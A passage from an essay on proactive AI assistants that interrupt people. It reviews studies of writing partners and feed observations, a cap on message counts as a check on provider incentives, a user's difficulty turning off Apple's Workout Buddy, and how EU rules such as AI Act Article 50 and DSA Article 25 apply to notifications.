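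Participants created 54 partners. They kept the triggers broad, switching on all three for 31 of the partners, and put the detail into the conditions. They used 35 of the partners in only one writing session. Their wishes were specific but mostly concerned the task at hand, which is a reason to let permissions expire. A request such as "Help me walk more until June" gives a phone more guidance than a permanent setting does, and it doesn't permit comments about other habits, such as drinking.

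The design also made suggestions easy to refuse. A small tag appeared at the side of the page and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Participants ignored 58% of the 1,100 suggestions, usually by continuing to type. Clicking the tag opened a question, such as how the writer might introduce an example, and several participants said questions left them in charge. Questions helped less when someone lacked the knowledge to answer them. One participant complained that being told something was missing was useless without being told what it was.

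This is early evidence. The study had no comparison group, everyone had an hour of training, and the partners' names and emojis gave them some character. Participants reported less comfortable experiences in another writing study, *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), which recruited 21 engineers from one technology company. Suggestions based on the software's own guesses improved their ratings of expressiveness, but participants reported problems with timing and perceived control.

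### Observations instead of instructions

An assistant can also tell people what it has noticed and leave the next step to them. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this with feeds of posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social platform where they work. They filled each feed with two or three subjects. After a person had scrolled past about 20 posts, a button appeared. Tapping it opened an observation, for example that 75% of the feed was food and fashion but the person tended to pause on travel. Below it were three or four options, including "Surprise me with something completely new".

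Fourteen people used this version, and another fourteen used the same language model in a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and responded only to messages. The first group browsed 7.4 categories of content on average, compared with 4.1 for the chat group. The first group rated their control over the feed at 5.14 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 for the chat group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51).

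Xie and Qi conclude that letting the AI speak first didn't make people feel less in control. But the groups were so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about half a point less control to one point more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who spoke first, because only one version offered options to click.

Agency scores differed more clearly, at 5.43 against 4.07. One of the three agency items measured whether people understood why the system recommended its content, and the observation had just given them part of the reason. It left out that the recommendation software received a larger reward when people clicked on the new posts, so a person could know exactly what the system had detected and still not know what it was designed to achieve.

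In earlier interviews, nine of twelve people preferred an AI that commented after several minutes of browsing to one that waited to be asked or one that commented after every refresh. One person said constant comments would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

### Reasons, originals and a message limit

For the walk message, a useful explanation might read, "This is based on your calendar and a forecast. You asked for help with walking. Nobody paid for this message." The owner could learn the message's sources and aim, and that it has no sponsor, in a few seconds, and the phone could show the explanation only on request. The explanation must come from the records of the software that selected the message, because a chat model's explanation without those records would be a guess.

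A summary needs a link to the original, so that an owner who reads only that Joe wanted somewhere cheaper can open his full message in one tap. Many people won't open it, and in the shopping experiment a summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews than after. The link is therefore most useful to people who already doubt the summary. For consequential messages, such as those from a doctor or a bank, the software could show the original first.

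A limit on the number of messages protects owners who never open an explanation. It also reduces the number of extra messages a provider sends because it gains from each one. In the earlier example, a provider that gained 1 from every delivered message sent 60 a month instead of 40, which lowered the total value to the owner from 40 to 30.

Suppose the owner now sets a limit of 40 messages a month. The provider still gains 1 from each message, but it gains the same whichever 40 it sends, so it has no reason to prefer bad ones. Adding 1 to the owner's benefit at every moment doesn't change how the moments rank. The phone therefore sends the 40 most useful messages, and their value to the owner returns to 40.

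The limit has to be about right. With a limit of 20, the value falls to 30 again because the phone leaves out useful messages. The software also has to guess early in the month whether better moments will come later. A limit doesn't help when some messages earn the provider more than others. If a restaurant pays 3 for a suggestion worth −1.2 to the owner, the suggestion scores 1.8 and displaces a reminder worth 1.5. Paid messages would need a separate limit, which the owner could set to zero.

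### The off switch

An off switch can fail in practice if it is hard to find. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how a cheerful British voice began praising him through his earphones at the gym one morning. It was Workout Buddy, an Apple feature he had apparently agreed to by clicking through a screen during an update. He spent much of his next few workouts searching his iPhone's menus for a way to turn it off, and asking Siri only confused him further.

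He eventually found the switch in the Workout app on his watch, where he had to turn the feature off separately for each type of exercise. After he silenced it for weightlifting, it still spoke the next day on the elliptical trainer. This is one user's account, and someone who wants encouragement only while running may like separate settings. But turning the voice off took a search and several more steps, when turning it on had taken one click.

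Selland concludes that software should wait until someone calls it, which is close to Weiser's motto for ubiquitous computing. That rule would also prevent reminders to leave for the dentist. A less drastic remedy is to let users choose from the notification itself whether to stop messages like it, all messages for the day, or all messages until further notice. Users who only have a switch for all notifications might put up with restaurant suggestions to keep the dentist reminders, while those who only have separate switches would still have Selland's problem.

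An assistant that its owner has turned off should also stay off after an update, and it shouldn't keep asking whether the owner has reconsidered. If the owner has come to depend on reminders, the assistant could offer a trial week without them, then list the ones it would have sent.

### What European law requires

Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative AI only where significant harm is likely, so the ban doesn't cover most notifications. The European Union's rules on transparency and interface design have no such requirement, but they were written mainly for chatbots, synthetic media and online platforms.

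| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Does it reach the walk message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output as AI-generated in a form that machines can read | Perhaps, if a language model wrote it |
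| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, except small firms | Don't deceive or manipulate users through the design of the interface | Probably not, if it comes from the phone's own software |
| Digital Fairness Act | Nobody yet | Not settled | Not yet |

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the article's duties, although the Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market longer to add machine-readable marks. It is unclear whether a one-way notification "interacts" with anyone. If it does, the provider could argue that its origin is obvious, since most people know that software writes the suggestions on their phones. The Act also lets providers tell people once, at the first interaction, so this duty does not require them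 to label each notification.

The marking duty fits summaries better, but a mark that only machines can read wouldn't help someone glancing at a lock screen. The duty also exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what they are given. Apple could claim this exception for a faithful summary, but could hardly claim it for one that reports an arrest warrant as an arrest. Article 50 separately requires a visible disclosure on some AI-written text published to inform the public, but a summary produced for one person's phone arguably isn't published.

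All these duties concern whether AI produced something. A company could comply with all of them without telling the phone's owner why the message came at 19:40, what the software held back or who benefits.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to addressing influence. It forbids online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission can issue guidelines on repeated requests for a choice the user has already made, and on services that are harder to leave than to join. Selland's experience resembles the second practice. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Instagram does this, while a workout app or a phone's calendar assistant generally doesn't. A suggestion from Muse inside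 Instagram might therefore fall under Article 25, while the same suggestion from a phone's operating system would not.

The article also excludes practices already covered by the EU's older consumer and data protection laws, which bind phone makers too. Under consumer law, a company generally can't hide the commercial purpose of a suggestion that is likely to affect a purchase, so a paid restaurant suggestion would need a label. When a company relies on consent to read people's calendars or messages, data protection law requires that they can withdraw that consent as easily as they gave it.

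The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could close some of the gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. As consumer law, the act could cover traders in general, not only platforms. To cover notifications, it would need to regulate the decision to interrupt someone, for example by requiring traders to record that decision and show the record on request.

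Without such a duty, the insurer that pays for each walk could remain almost invisible to the phone's owner. Going for a walk isn't a purchase, so the consumer rule on hidden commercial purposes probably wouldn't apply. If the phone's maker sent the insurer data about the owner's walks, data protection law would require the maker to disclose the insurer's name, or at least what kind of company it is. The maker could do that in a privacy notice that the owner accepted when setting up the phone, without changing the message at 19:40.
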